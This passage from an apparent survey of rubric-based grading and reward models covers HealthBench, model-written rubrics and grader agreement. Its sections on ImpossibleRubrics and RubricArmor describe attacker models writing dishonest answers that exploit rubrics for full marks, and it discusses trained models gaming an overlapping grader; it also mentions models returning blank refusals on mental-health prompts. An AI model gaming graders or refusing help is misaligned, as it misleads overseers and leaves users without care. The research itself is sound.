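The total is −3 out of a possible 25. The first two criteria overlap, but together they form a three-level scale. An immediate call for help earns 10 points, a late one earns nothing, and no call loses 10. The last criterion is compound, and graders often mark such criteria leniently, but here the grader gave no points for discussing the dose without stating it.

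Penalties for omissions also apply to blank replies. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Two models sometimes refused and returned nothing, and those blank replies scored near or below zero. Although a blank reply makes no false claims, it can lose points for failing to direct someone to emergency help.

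HealthBench combines criteria written for one conversation with criteria that apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 41,180 criteria in the rubrics for 3,474 of the conversations. About 85% were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from a shared set of 34 that physicians had agreed on. About 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid. OpenAI used the shared criteria to check its grader against physicians' verdicts.

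The rubrics describe behaviour in detail but aren't labelled by medical specialty, so a developer can see that a model communicates well but not whether it handles psychiatry well. Flathers and colleagues had to use a language model to screen all 5,000 conversations for those about mental health, and have three clinicians review the results. Kimi K2.6 scored highest on the mental health conversations, with 63% of the available points, while its successor, Kimi K3, earned 57%. The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison also scored slightly below their predecessors. A model can evidently become more capable in general without meeting more of the physicians' criteria.

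### Rubrics as Rewards

HealthBench measures finished models. Gunjal and colleagues, who used definitions of the same kind for training, set four requirements for a rubric:

- It should rest on expert knowledge, either from people or from a good reference answer.
- It should cover several aspects of quality, including common mistakes.
- It should give more weight to what matters most.
- Each criterion should be self-contained.

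A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers. It was told to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and averaged 7.5. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The essential criteria are that the answer gives the correct formula and recommends about 150 milliequivalents (the unit for such doses). An important criterion is that it explains why the doctor should not correct the whole imbalance at once.

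For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model using the same four equally weighted criteria for every prompt. An answer had to be factually correct, complete, concise and helpful. These criteria don't specify details such as the right dose, so the grader has to work them out. They produced a worse model than the prompt-specific rubrics did, which the researchers attribute to the generic criteria omitting each question's requirements and typical mistakes.

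Some generic definitions are narrower. *Health-SCORE* offers a reusable list of criteria for medicine, with step-by-step marking rules for some of them. The criteria include avoiding inappropriate antibiotics, warning of a medication's risks, and providing a combination of therapies. The criterion about risks fits the ibuprofen question well, but the one about combining therapies would push the model towards adding drugs that the patient doesn't need. A reusable list therefore needs a way to select the criteria that apply to each prompt.

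#### Weighted sums and overall scores

Gunjal and colleagues turned their prompt-specific rubrics into rewards in two ways. In the first, the grader judged each criterion separately and software computed a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the second, the grader read the whole rubric, including these labels, and gave one overall score from 1 to 10.

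The overall score produced the stronger models. Its relative improvement over the bare 1-to-10 definition was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weights offer more control but can be brittle. However, with an overall score, the grader decides how to trade one criterion against another, and the developer cannot trace a low score to a particular line.

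The wording of the pitfalls may have put the weighted sum at a disadvantage. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls as good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation, so that meeting one would raise the score. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes an answer that "does not mention" the risks of correcting the imbalance too quickly, which is a fault. If the grader saw that wording and software added 0.9 for a "yes", an answer would earn credit for leaving out the warning.

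In a separate test of the rubric's parts, labels and pitfalls had surprisingly little benefit. The trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with the full rubrics, 37.2% without pitfalls, 38.8% without labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model struggles to predict which mistakes will matter, though inconsistent wording could also be a reason. The clearest result is that including more than the essential criteria helped.

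#### The HealthBench comparison

Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics by training models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing them on 1,000 others. All three rubric-based versions used the overall score.

| What the grader received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A simple 1-to-10 scale | 23.9% |
| A 1-to-10 scale and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
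| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Training the model to imitate experts' answers, with no grader at all, gave only 20.4%.

The largest improvement came from replacing the simple scale with anything more specific. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, and a rubric written without one added 8.1. That 0.3-point gap is too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference answer. Expert knowledge and a rubric together did better than either alone.

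The model-written rubrics also scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians' rubrics, but that gap is too small to show that they were better. In the test of the rubric's parts, what appears to be the same training recipe scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%, so differences of about a point may be noise. It is best to treat the two kinds of rubric as tied. Even so, a model can write thousands of rubrics quickly, which is a strong reason to use one when good reference answers are available.

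Rubrics also made weaker graders more useful. When Qwen-7B supplied the reward, switching from the simple scale to a rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the score rose from 25.3% to 27.9%, and with Qwen-14B it rose by only 0.1 points. A small grader with a rubric therefore produced a better model than a larger grader with the simple scale, although the uneven gains suggest that chance affected each run.

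The main results have a serious weakness because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the trained models' HealthBench answers. If a model had learned to write text that GPT-4o-mini scores too highly, its score could have risen without its medical advice improving. The multiple-choice results are more reassuring because software can check them against an answer key, but the gains there were much smaller. The reference panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used avoids this overlap.

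### Constitutions and model specifications

A rubric for one prompt cannot guide a model on questions nobody anticipated. Some AI companies have therefore written book-length definitions that cover a model's behaviour in general, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec.

*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes the constitution as an 84-page document, addressed mainly to Claude, that explains the reasons for the values Anthropic wants it to adopt. OpenAI, by contrast, says it wrote the Model Spec primarily for people, so that employees, users and policymakers can debate what the model should do.

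The Model Spec separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users and developers can change. For grey areas, it lists considerations to weigh against one another. For example, an agent deciding whether to take a risky action should favour reversible steps and avoid unpleasant surprises, but should also finish the task efficiently. Weighing these considerations takes judgement, so two careful graders could reach different conclusions.

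Even a very intelligent grader needs more than a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is an objective answer, but cannot settle which trade-offs people want. A written rule also gives people something specific to dispute and revise. This argument applies to graders as much as to the models they train. A better grader may know more about kidneys, but the developer still has to decide how much to penalize a missing alternative relative to a false claim.

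A long document is hard to use directly as a grading definition because the grader has to find the relevant passages, resolve any conflict between them and reduce the result to a number. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tackles this by using Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 rubric items. Each item has a description of the behaviour, a scoring scale, guidance for the grader and the passage it came from. Developers can then weight the items separately and trace any disputed score back to the original text.

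Other developers give the grader the document's principles more directly. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model, lists alignment to a constitution among the rewards that a grader supplies. Before relying on such a reward, the model's developers compare how much the scores vary between different answers to a prompt with how much they vary when the grader rescores the same answer. If the two are similar, the grader is mostly adding noise, and the definition or the grader needs work.

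A broad definition also has to apply to every kind of prompt where it matters. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares a grader that applies a constitution with one that scores helpfulness. In one experiment, the constitution grader scored only the plainly worded half of the training prompts, and the helpfulness grader scored the other half, which had been rewritten as mathematics. Two of the three models tested ended up close to where training with the helpfulness grader alone had left them. For those two, the constitution did little to counteract the narrower definition used on the mathematical prompts.

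These documents also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false premises and to remove guidance meant for older models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another revision on 29 October. An answer that met the definition in July might not meet it in November, so developers need to record which version the grader used for each score before comparing training runs.

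## Definitions written or revised by a model

When every prompt needs its own rubric, a language model usually writes the rubrics, because few developers can pay experts to write so many. Physicians spent 11 months writing HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations, and Gunjal and colleagues trained on about four times as many prompts.

### Working from the question alone

The simplest method is to give a model the question and ask for a list of criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions that each come with a better and a worse answer. Without a rubric, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of 350 pairs. With a rubric it had written from the question alone, it did so in 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to generic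 criteria that distract the grader. Ties may also have contributed, because vague criteria often produce the same score for both answers.

Newer models write much better rubrics from the same starting point. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several models write rubrics for JudgeBench questions and used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader each time. The grader chose correctly in 61.5% of pairs when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and in 85.4% when GLM-5.1 did. A rubric can evidently supply knowledge that the grader lacks. If the model writing the rubric works out the right answer and states it in a criterion, the grader only has to check for a match.

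### Learning from answers

A writer can also turn the contents of an expert's reference answer into criteria. If a pharmacist's reply to the ibuprofen question recommends paracetamol, the rubric can require paracetamol by name. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics train a better model when the writer has a reference answer. However, a single answer doesn't show which of its features are essential. If the pharmacist also suggested a heat pack, the rubric might penalise good replies that don't mention one.

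Comparing several answers helps with this. The writer reads a better and a worse answer and lists criteria that separate them. Given the two ibuprofen replies, a model would probably identify the false claim that drinking water makes a full dose safe, which it might never have generated from the question alone. Pairs of similar quality are the most informative, since a comparison with nonsense shows only that an answer should make sense. Chasing the Tail, a method from 2025, therefore refines the criteria until they distinguish good answers from one another. Yang and colleagues tested it on nine sets of answer pairs covering subjects from mathematics to safety. Its rubrics ranked 74.0% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the questions alone.

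### Splitting coarse criteria

Shen and colleagues' own method splits criteria that are too easy to meet into narrower ones. A model writes a first rubric after reading eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then splits any criterion that more than two of the eight answers meet. For example, "discusses the risk to the kidneys" might become "states that ibuprofen can worsen kidney disease" and "lists symptoms that need urgent care".

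Two filters then remove bad criteria. One discards any criterion that favours the answers of a small model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. The other discards criteria that largely repeat an existing one. The process stops after 15 rejections, and by then the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The first filter is reliable only if GPT-4o's answers are better in every respect. If they were more padded, the filter would discard a sound criterion against padding.

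A longer rubric can also count the same quality twice. Two criteria about kidney damage will often be right or wrong together, so giving both full weight lets kidney damage dominate the score. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that a weighted rubric picks the wrong answer, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

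Here $w$ contains the weights, $\mu$ measures how closely each criterion's verdict follows the true preference, and $\Sigma$ measures the size of the criteria's errors and how much those errors coincide. More informative criteria lower the limit, and shared errors raise it. Measuring $\mu$ requires pairs with known winners, but a developer can estimate the overlap between criteria from unlabelled answers. The method therefore gives less weight to criteria that overlap.

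With these rubrics, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 55.6% to 73.3%. Weighting the criteria equally gave 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from the criteria rather than their weights. Accuracy was only 62.3% when all the sample answers came from GPT-4o, so their source mattered more than the weights. GPT-4o had also written both answers in every test pair, so Gemini's samples probably supplied facts and solutions that GPT-4o didn't know, which may account for much of the gain.

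The method also did less well when Yang and colleagues tested it. The equal-weights version averaged 72.1% on their nine sets, behind Chasing the Tail, which Shen and colleagues had found to be the weaker method. On safety questions, it scored 80.9%, while rubrics written from the question alone scored 89.9%. Developers should compare methods on their own tasks before generating thousands of rubrics with any of them.

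### Training the writer with the grader

The methods above leave the rubric writer's weights unchanged. Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains both the writer and the grader. Each starts as a copy of Qwen3-8B and first learns by imitating example rubrics and judgments. Training then alternates between two steps, using pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one:

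- The writer stays fixed while the grader learns. The grader earns a reward when it uses the writer's rubric to choose the preferred answer.
- The grader stays fixed while the writer learns. The writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the grader to the preferred answer.

If the grader and the rubric writer changed at the same time, each would have to keep adapting to changes in the other. The grader is trained first because the writer's rewards are noisier, depending on both the rubric it happens to produce and the grader's mistakes.

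The pair trained together with reinforcement learning averaged 74.8% across a range of preference tests. An untrained Qwen3-8B doing both jobs averaged 58.9%, and a pair trained separately, by imitation alone, averaged 70.1%. The two pairs differed in two ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain came from training the models together and how much from using reinforcement learning.

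Another weakness of the reward is that the writer benefits whenever the grader chooses correctly, even if the criteria are poor reasons for the choice. The two models could settle on criteria that work only for this grader. When Yang and colleagues gave the trained writer's rubrics to GPT-4.1-mini, the average was 68.5%, slightly below the average for rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote from the question with no special training. They attribute the weak result to the subjects the writer was trained on, but the change of grader may also have contributed.

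### Revising a definition to match human grades

In ordinary training, the definition stays fixed and the answers change. The loop can also run in reverse. People grade a set of answers once, and software then revises the definition until the grader's scores match theirs:

$$D^* = \arg\max_D \; A\big(\{J(x_i, y_i, D)\}, \{h_i\}\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the human grade for answer $y_i$, and $A$ measures agreement between the two sets of scores. The grader's weights don't change.

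*A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Shomer and colleagues, 2024) presents an early example, GradeOpt. The researchers used it to score teachers' written answers to questions about teaching mathematics, with roughly 230 to 265 graded answers per question. GPT-4o scored a batch of answers, and software picked out those whose scores differed from the human graders' scores. GPT-4o then explained the differences and wrote rules to prevent them. GradeOpt added these rules below the experts' original rubric, which it left unchanged.

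Chu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the first question, the added rules raised kappa from 0.76 to 0.88.

A revision can correct some scores and make others wrong, but overall accuracy shows only the net change. Suppose the grader gets 80 of 100 decisions right. An edit that corrects six errors and introduces two raises the total to 84, and so does one that corrects ten and introduces six. The RubricWorld system (Pu, Li and colleagues, *RUBRICWORLD*, 2026) therefore records corrections and new errors separately. It does so at every boundary on the scale, such as the one between a 3 and a 4, because a stricter rule for a 4 can correctly lower some scores and wrongly lower others.

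In each round, a language model proposes five edits to the rubric. A small predictor, trained on the measured effects of earlier edits, estimates what each would correct and what it would make worse, given the current rubric. Software then regrades answers using only the most promising edit, which reduces calls to the grader. Rejected edits still provide training data for the predictor.

The biggest gains came on ASAP2.0, a collection of student essays with human scores from 1 to 6. GPT-5 mini gave exactly the human score on 18.2% of the essays at the start and 46.7% after five rounds. The best competing method reached 24.1%, and GradeOpt reached 21.8%. The starting rate was barely better than picking one of the six scores at random, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the final grader still missed the human score on more than half of the essays. On a set of short answers, GradeOpt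 reached 82.9%, slightly better than RubricWorld's 81.2%.

### Overfitting to a small graded sample

A revised definition can fit the graded answers too closely. One of GradeOpt's added rules gave full marks to answers that explained equal proportions and mentioned conditions such as the same time of day and angle of the sun. The rule included a whole answer from the training sample as its example. This rule fixes the score for that answer, but it may do little to improve grading for teachers who express the same idea differently.

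Chu and colleagues tested the revised guidelines on new answers from new teachers across the United States, with more than 1,200 answers to each of two questions. The table shows Cohen's kappa.

| | Experts' guideline | Revised guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, original sample | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Question 1, national sample | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Question 2, original sample | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Question 2, national sample | 0.59 | 0.70 |

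The revisions still helped in the national sample, but much less. On the first question, revising the guideline again with 100 graded answers from the new group raised kappa from 0.52 to 0.64.

Holding back some graded answers to choose between revisions helps, but a small sample can still lead to the wrong choice. GradeOpt held back a tenth of each question's answers. For the first question, that was about 26 answers, so one answer could change accuracy by almost four percentage points. When many revisions are tried, the one that scores highest on those 26 answers may have done so only by chance.

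GradeOpt limits the damage by stopping when the score on held-back data no longer improves. RubricWorld checks each proposed edit on held-out answers it hasn't used before. It accepts an edit only with strong statistical evidence that the edit corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets and spoils no more than 8% of correct decisions. This check appears to reduce new errors, since edits spoiled 3.2% of correct decisions with it and 14.2% when they were accepted based on the predictor's output alone. However, the edits selected for testing corrected only 16.2% of their target errors on average, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% requirement.

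A different safeguard is to learn rules for writing rubrics instead of revising one rubric. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, had GPT-5.4 analyze a smaller grader's mistakes and propose advice on writing criteria that could not mention anything specific to the question. The advice improved agreement with human scores in 27 of 30 cases, which covered ten school questions with three starting instructions each.

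Even here, some overfitting remained. In one case, advice that had improved agreement on the held-back answers lowered it from 0.525 to 0.480 on new ones. Starting from an expert's rubric doesn't guarantee a good result either. On four of the ten questions, the grader's agreement with people was lower with the experts' rubric than with none. Those rubrics often use phrases such as "partially correct", which experienced human graders know how to interpret.

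The students were trying to answer the question, so agreement on their answers also does not test the larger risk that an optimiser could favour outputs that the rubric rewards but that do not answer the question.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone writes an answer to exploit a model-written rubric. They built 169 tasks, each with a small packet of documents and a question that asks for a conclusion the documents cannot support, for example because the evidence is too thin or credible sources contradict each other. An honest answer has to point out the problem. Each task also has a certificate that lists what an honest answer must say and which claims the evidence doesn't support.

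The test has four stages:

1. A rubric writer reads the question and documents and writes a 100-point rubric. Its instructions don't mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. A grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the attacker's answer and an honest answer written in advance.
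4. A checker, also Claude Opus 5, compares the attacker's answer with the certificate, which the rubric writer never saw.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

In one task, the question demands a single definitive probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. They contain no figure from which to calculate a probability. A Claude Sonnet model wrote this rubric, shown here in shortened form:

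| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives one percentage to one decimal place | 15 |
| Uses no hedging | 15 |
| Gives 0.0% for prevention, because no trials exist | 20 |
| Gives 0.0% or about 50.0% for hospital patients | 20 |
| Justifies the number by the definition of very low certainty | 15 |
| Explains how the number was derived | 10 |
| Uses only the supplied documents | 5 |

Under the third criterion, a lack of evidence counts as evidence of no effect. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, that the documents don't support any estimate, scored 36. The grader applied the rubric as written, so a more accurate grader would not have solved the problem.

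Qin and colleagues compared eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks and on a harder set of 45. They chose those 45 because at least two of three reference models had written exploitable rubrics for each task, so the set's high exploitation rates don't represent ordinary tasks. The table lists some of the writers and the share of each writer's rubrics that was exploited.

| Rubric writer | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
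|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

Rubrics made directly from the certificates were exploited in none of the 45 hard tasks. A rubric can therefore reward honesty on these questions, although the result was partly guaranteed because the checker used the same certificates. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64%, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can give an attacker a list of false claims to make.

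Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Whether a rubric was exploitable also depended largely on luck. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that were exploitable and some that weren't.

The rates depend heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues rechecked 45 of Opus 5's rubrics, using attack answers and scores they had already collected and changing only the checking model and its settings. The share of rubrics flagged as exploited was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two checkers flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged. The main results also used an Opus 5 checker, so 8–26% may be an underestimate. But no independent human graders settled the disputed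 cases, and the stricter checkers may have penalised minor omissions.

Without a deliberate attacker, the rubrics performed much better. On 18 of the hard tasks, a model that couldn't see the rubric wrote five answers to each, and software kept the one that scored highest. The rubric selected an honest answer in all 13 tasks where there was one. In the other five, none of the answers was honest. Model-written rubrics can therefore help choose among ordinary answers but still be unsafe under stronger optimisation. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between these two tests, because the trained model doesn't set out to deceive but gets many chances to discover what scores well.

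### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang and colleagues' method, RubricArmor, uses such attacks to improve the rubric before training. Other methods keep updating the rubric during training.

Suppose the ibuprofen rubric again has only the three criteria that answer B met in full. An attacker writes a reply like answer B that has a serious fault but should still meet all three. The grader confirms that the reply gets full marks. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and matters to the patient.

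If both checks succeed, a repair model makes the smallest change that would catch this fault and similar ones. The grader then scores the bad reply again to make sure it loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the useful criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

On the nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics ranked 77.1% correctly, compared with 74.0% for Chasing the Tail and 70.1% for the initial rubrics. The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics. On JudgeBench, for instance, the average rose from 4.4 criteria to 4.7. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, probably because some of the repairs then addressed faults that no real answer would have. It was 72.8% when the answers were written out and met the rubric but had no deliberate fault.

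Training with the rubrics also produced better models. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 everyday prompts and measured each in five ways. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. On difficult HealthBench conversations, which were not used in training, it raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 28.9% to 32.2%, while the best competing method reached 30.8%. GPT-4.1 graded these tests and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, so the two related graders may share some mistakes.

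None of these tests measures how often a new attacker could exploit the repaired rubrics. The same model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so it may miss its own errors. A model that treats a lack of trials as a probability of zero could approve the 0.0% answer about ivermectin and leave the rubric unchanged. Using a different model as the quality judge would be a sensible precaution.

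## How accurate graders are on a fixed set of answers

Even a well-written definition fails if the grader misapplies it. Researchers measure how often that happens by collecting a fixed set of answers, asking people to grade them, and comparing the grader's verdicts with the people's grades.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the human match. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people mark 90% of criteria as met, a grader that always replies "met" will agree with them 90% of the time.

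Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader and the human each kept their usual rate of "met" verdicts but chose independently. For the grader that always replies "met", $p_e$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which equals its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

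Macro-F1 scores the two verdicts separately and averages the results. The F1 score for "met" combines precision $P$, the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right, with recall $R$, the share of met criteria that the grader finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The grader that always replies "met" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 for "met" is 0.95. It never finds an unmet criterion, so its F1 for "not met" is 0, and the average of the two F1 scores is about 0.47.

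Now take a grader that does read the answers. Of 90 met criteria it credits 84, and of 10 unmet criteria it rejects 6.

| | Always replies "met" | Reads the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Specificity | 0 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity is the share of met criteria that the grader credits, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Specificity matters most when optimising against the grader, because crediting an unmet criterion rewards an answer for something it lacks. Kappa and macro-F1 don't show whether a grader's mistakes are mostly lenient or strict.

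The gap between raw agreement and kappa is just as wide in real data. *Does the Citation Matter?*, a study of the health summaries that Google shows above its search results, used a program to code the quality of websites. On one criterion, the program agreed with people 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26. On another, it agreed 79% of the time, and kappa was 0.56. These figures are rough because each is based on only 29 judgments.

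When a grader scores answers on a scale, the measure of accuracy should count large errors more than small ones. Quadratic weighted kappa does this by squaring the distance between the grader's score and the human's. If the human gave a 2, a 5 from the grader counts nine times as much as a 3. Mean absolute error is simpler, since it is just the average distance.

### Graders compared with physicians

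OpenAI validated its HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians who had judged 29,511 model answers by the 34 shared criteria. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.709. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test with the same prompt and settings on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and got 0.707. On the same measure, the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681.

The result has held up, but it doesn't cover criteria written for a single conversation, which seem to differ from the shared ones. Google's summaries met 91% of the shared criteria for accuracy and completeness, but only 43% of the conversation-specific criteria. A grader could do well on the shared criteria and still grade poorly on criteria about a specific dose or drug interaction.

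The grader also seems to miss errors that a criterion doesn't name. GPT-4.1 passed 93.4% of the summaries on a general check for factual errors. In 28% of those that passed, it also found a specific claim that physicians had flagged as inaccurate or potentially harmful. Some of those claims may have been harmful without being false, but the gap is a good reason to name likely errors in the rubric.

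*ClinConsensus* compares physicians with one another on a larger scale. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, judged the same answers from 11 models to 250 Chinese medical cases, using 30 criteria per case, which gave 82,500 matched pairs of verdicts. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 across the 11 models. The researchers then compared three graders with each group.

| Grader | Macro-F1 with group 1 | Macro-F1 with group 2 |
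|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

Surprisingly, a small model with no special training matched or beat GPT-5.1, probably because GPT-5.1 was stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A strict grader gives less unearned credit, but it also withholds credit from answers that deserve it. The choice of grader also changed the rankings. GPT-5.1 and the trained Qwen model agreed on only two of the top three medical models.

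The physicians agreed more often on DeepSeek V3.2's answers (0.837) than on Kimi K2.5's (0.706). The answers they disagreed on were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. Training can change how explicit a model's answers are, so how closely people can agree may shift during a run.

### When the human graders disagree

If two doctors each judge 90% of criteria correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of criteria. A perfect grader would agree with each doctor 90% of the time, because each doctor is wrong on the other 10%. A grader that made exactly the same mistakes as one doctor would agree with that doctor 100% of the time but be right on only 90% of criteria.

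Once a grader agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, higher agreement is hard to interpret. The grader could be more accurate than a typical person, or it could have learned the habits of the people who supplied the labels. Either could explain the lead of the Qwen model trained on physicians' verdicts. Its test answers came from models it hadn't seen in training, which shows that it can grade new models but doesn't show which explanation is right.

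Rao and Callison-Burch show that a grader can match human scores more often than human raters do without reading the answers. On a set of answers to questions from a Reddit forum, each human rater matched the others' average score 55.4% of the time, and three language models matched the human scores 65.0–71.6% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched them 68.1% of the time. On another set, a rule that always predicted the same score reached 60.0%, more than any of the three language models. Developers should therefore test a few such rules before they trust an agreement figure.

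High agreement between graders does not show that they agree with people. On all seven sets that Rao and Callison-Burch scored on scales, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On one set of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between graders and 0.31 between graders and people. Noisy human labels could explain part of that gap, but mistakes shared by the graders would also produce it.

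### Simple and elaborate grading methods

Developers often try to improve a grader by adding steps. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the policy institute RAND tested whether this works. They had five language models grade four sets of material that experts had already scored: school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers about biology techniques, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA.

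The simplest method put the experts' whole rubric into one prompt and asked for one score. The others were:

- A separate call for each item on a list, with the results added up.
- A model that split the rubric into smaller criteria, which software then weighted.
- A model that rewrote the rubric in more detail.
- Software that searched for a better prompt by trying versions on synthetic answers.

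The table shows GPT-4.1's mean absolute error with each method, as a share of the scoring scale. Lower is better, and a dash marks an untested combination.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| One call per item | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Split and weighted criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
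| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Prompt search | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single call clearly performed best on harmful requests and DNA orders. On essays and biology, several methods were so close that chance could explain the difference. But using one call per item helped some weaker models. For example, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155.

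Dev and colleagues sensibly recommend the single call as the default. The table supports this better than their headline figure, a fall in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, because that figure compares the method with older or smaller graders. The single prompt contained a full expert rubric, so the result does not favour short definitions. The additions that failed to help were mostly procedures built around the rubric. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompt search adapted too closely to the synthetic answers, which probably differed from real ones.

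The study also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants graded the 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the administrative assistants' on the essays, a statistically significant difference. On biology its error was also lower, but not significantly. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. With only three people in each group, this is a pilot, but it suggests that paying non-experts to grade is a poor use of money when a good rubric exists.

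### Variation between repeated runs

A grader can give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 pairs of answers and criteria, it repeated its verdict on 71 of them, or 87%. Jev, one of the decision models, was steadier, changing about 3% of its verdicts at least once over five passes through a set of chemistry answers.

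Averaging repeated calls reduces this kind of error, and four calls halve its standard deviation if the variation is independent. Averaging does not correct mistakes the grader makes every time, so a perfectly repeatable grader can still often be wrong. Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, gave identical verdicts in two runs a few minutes apart, yet in one of its settings it matched the human score on only 41% of criteria for a set of whole dialogues.

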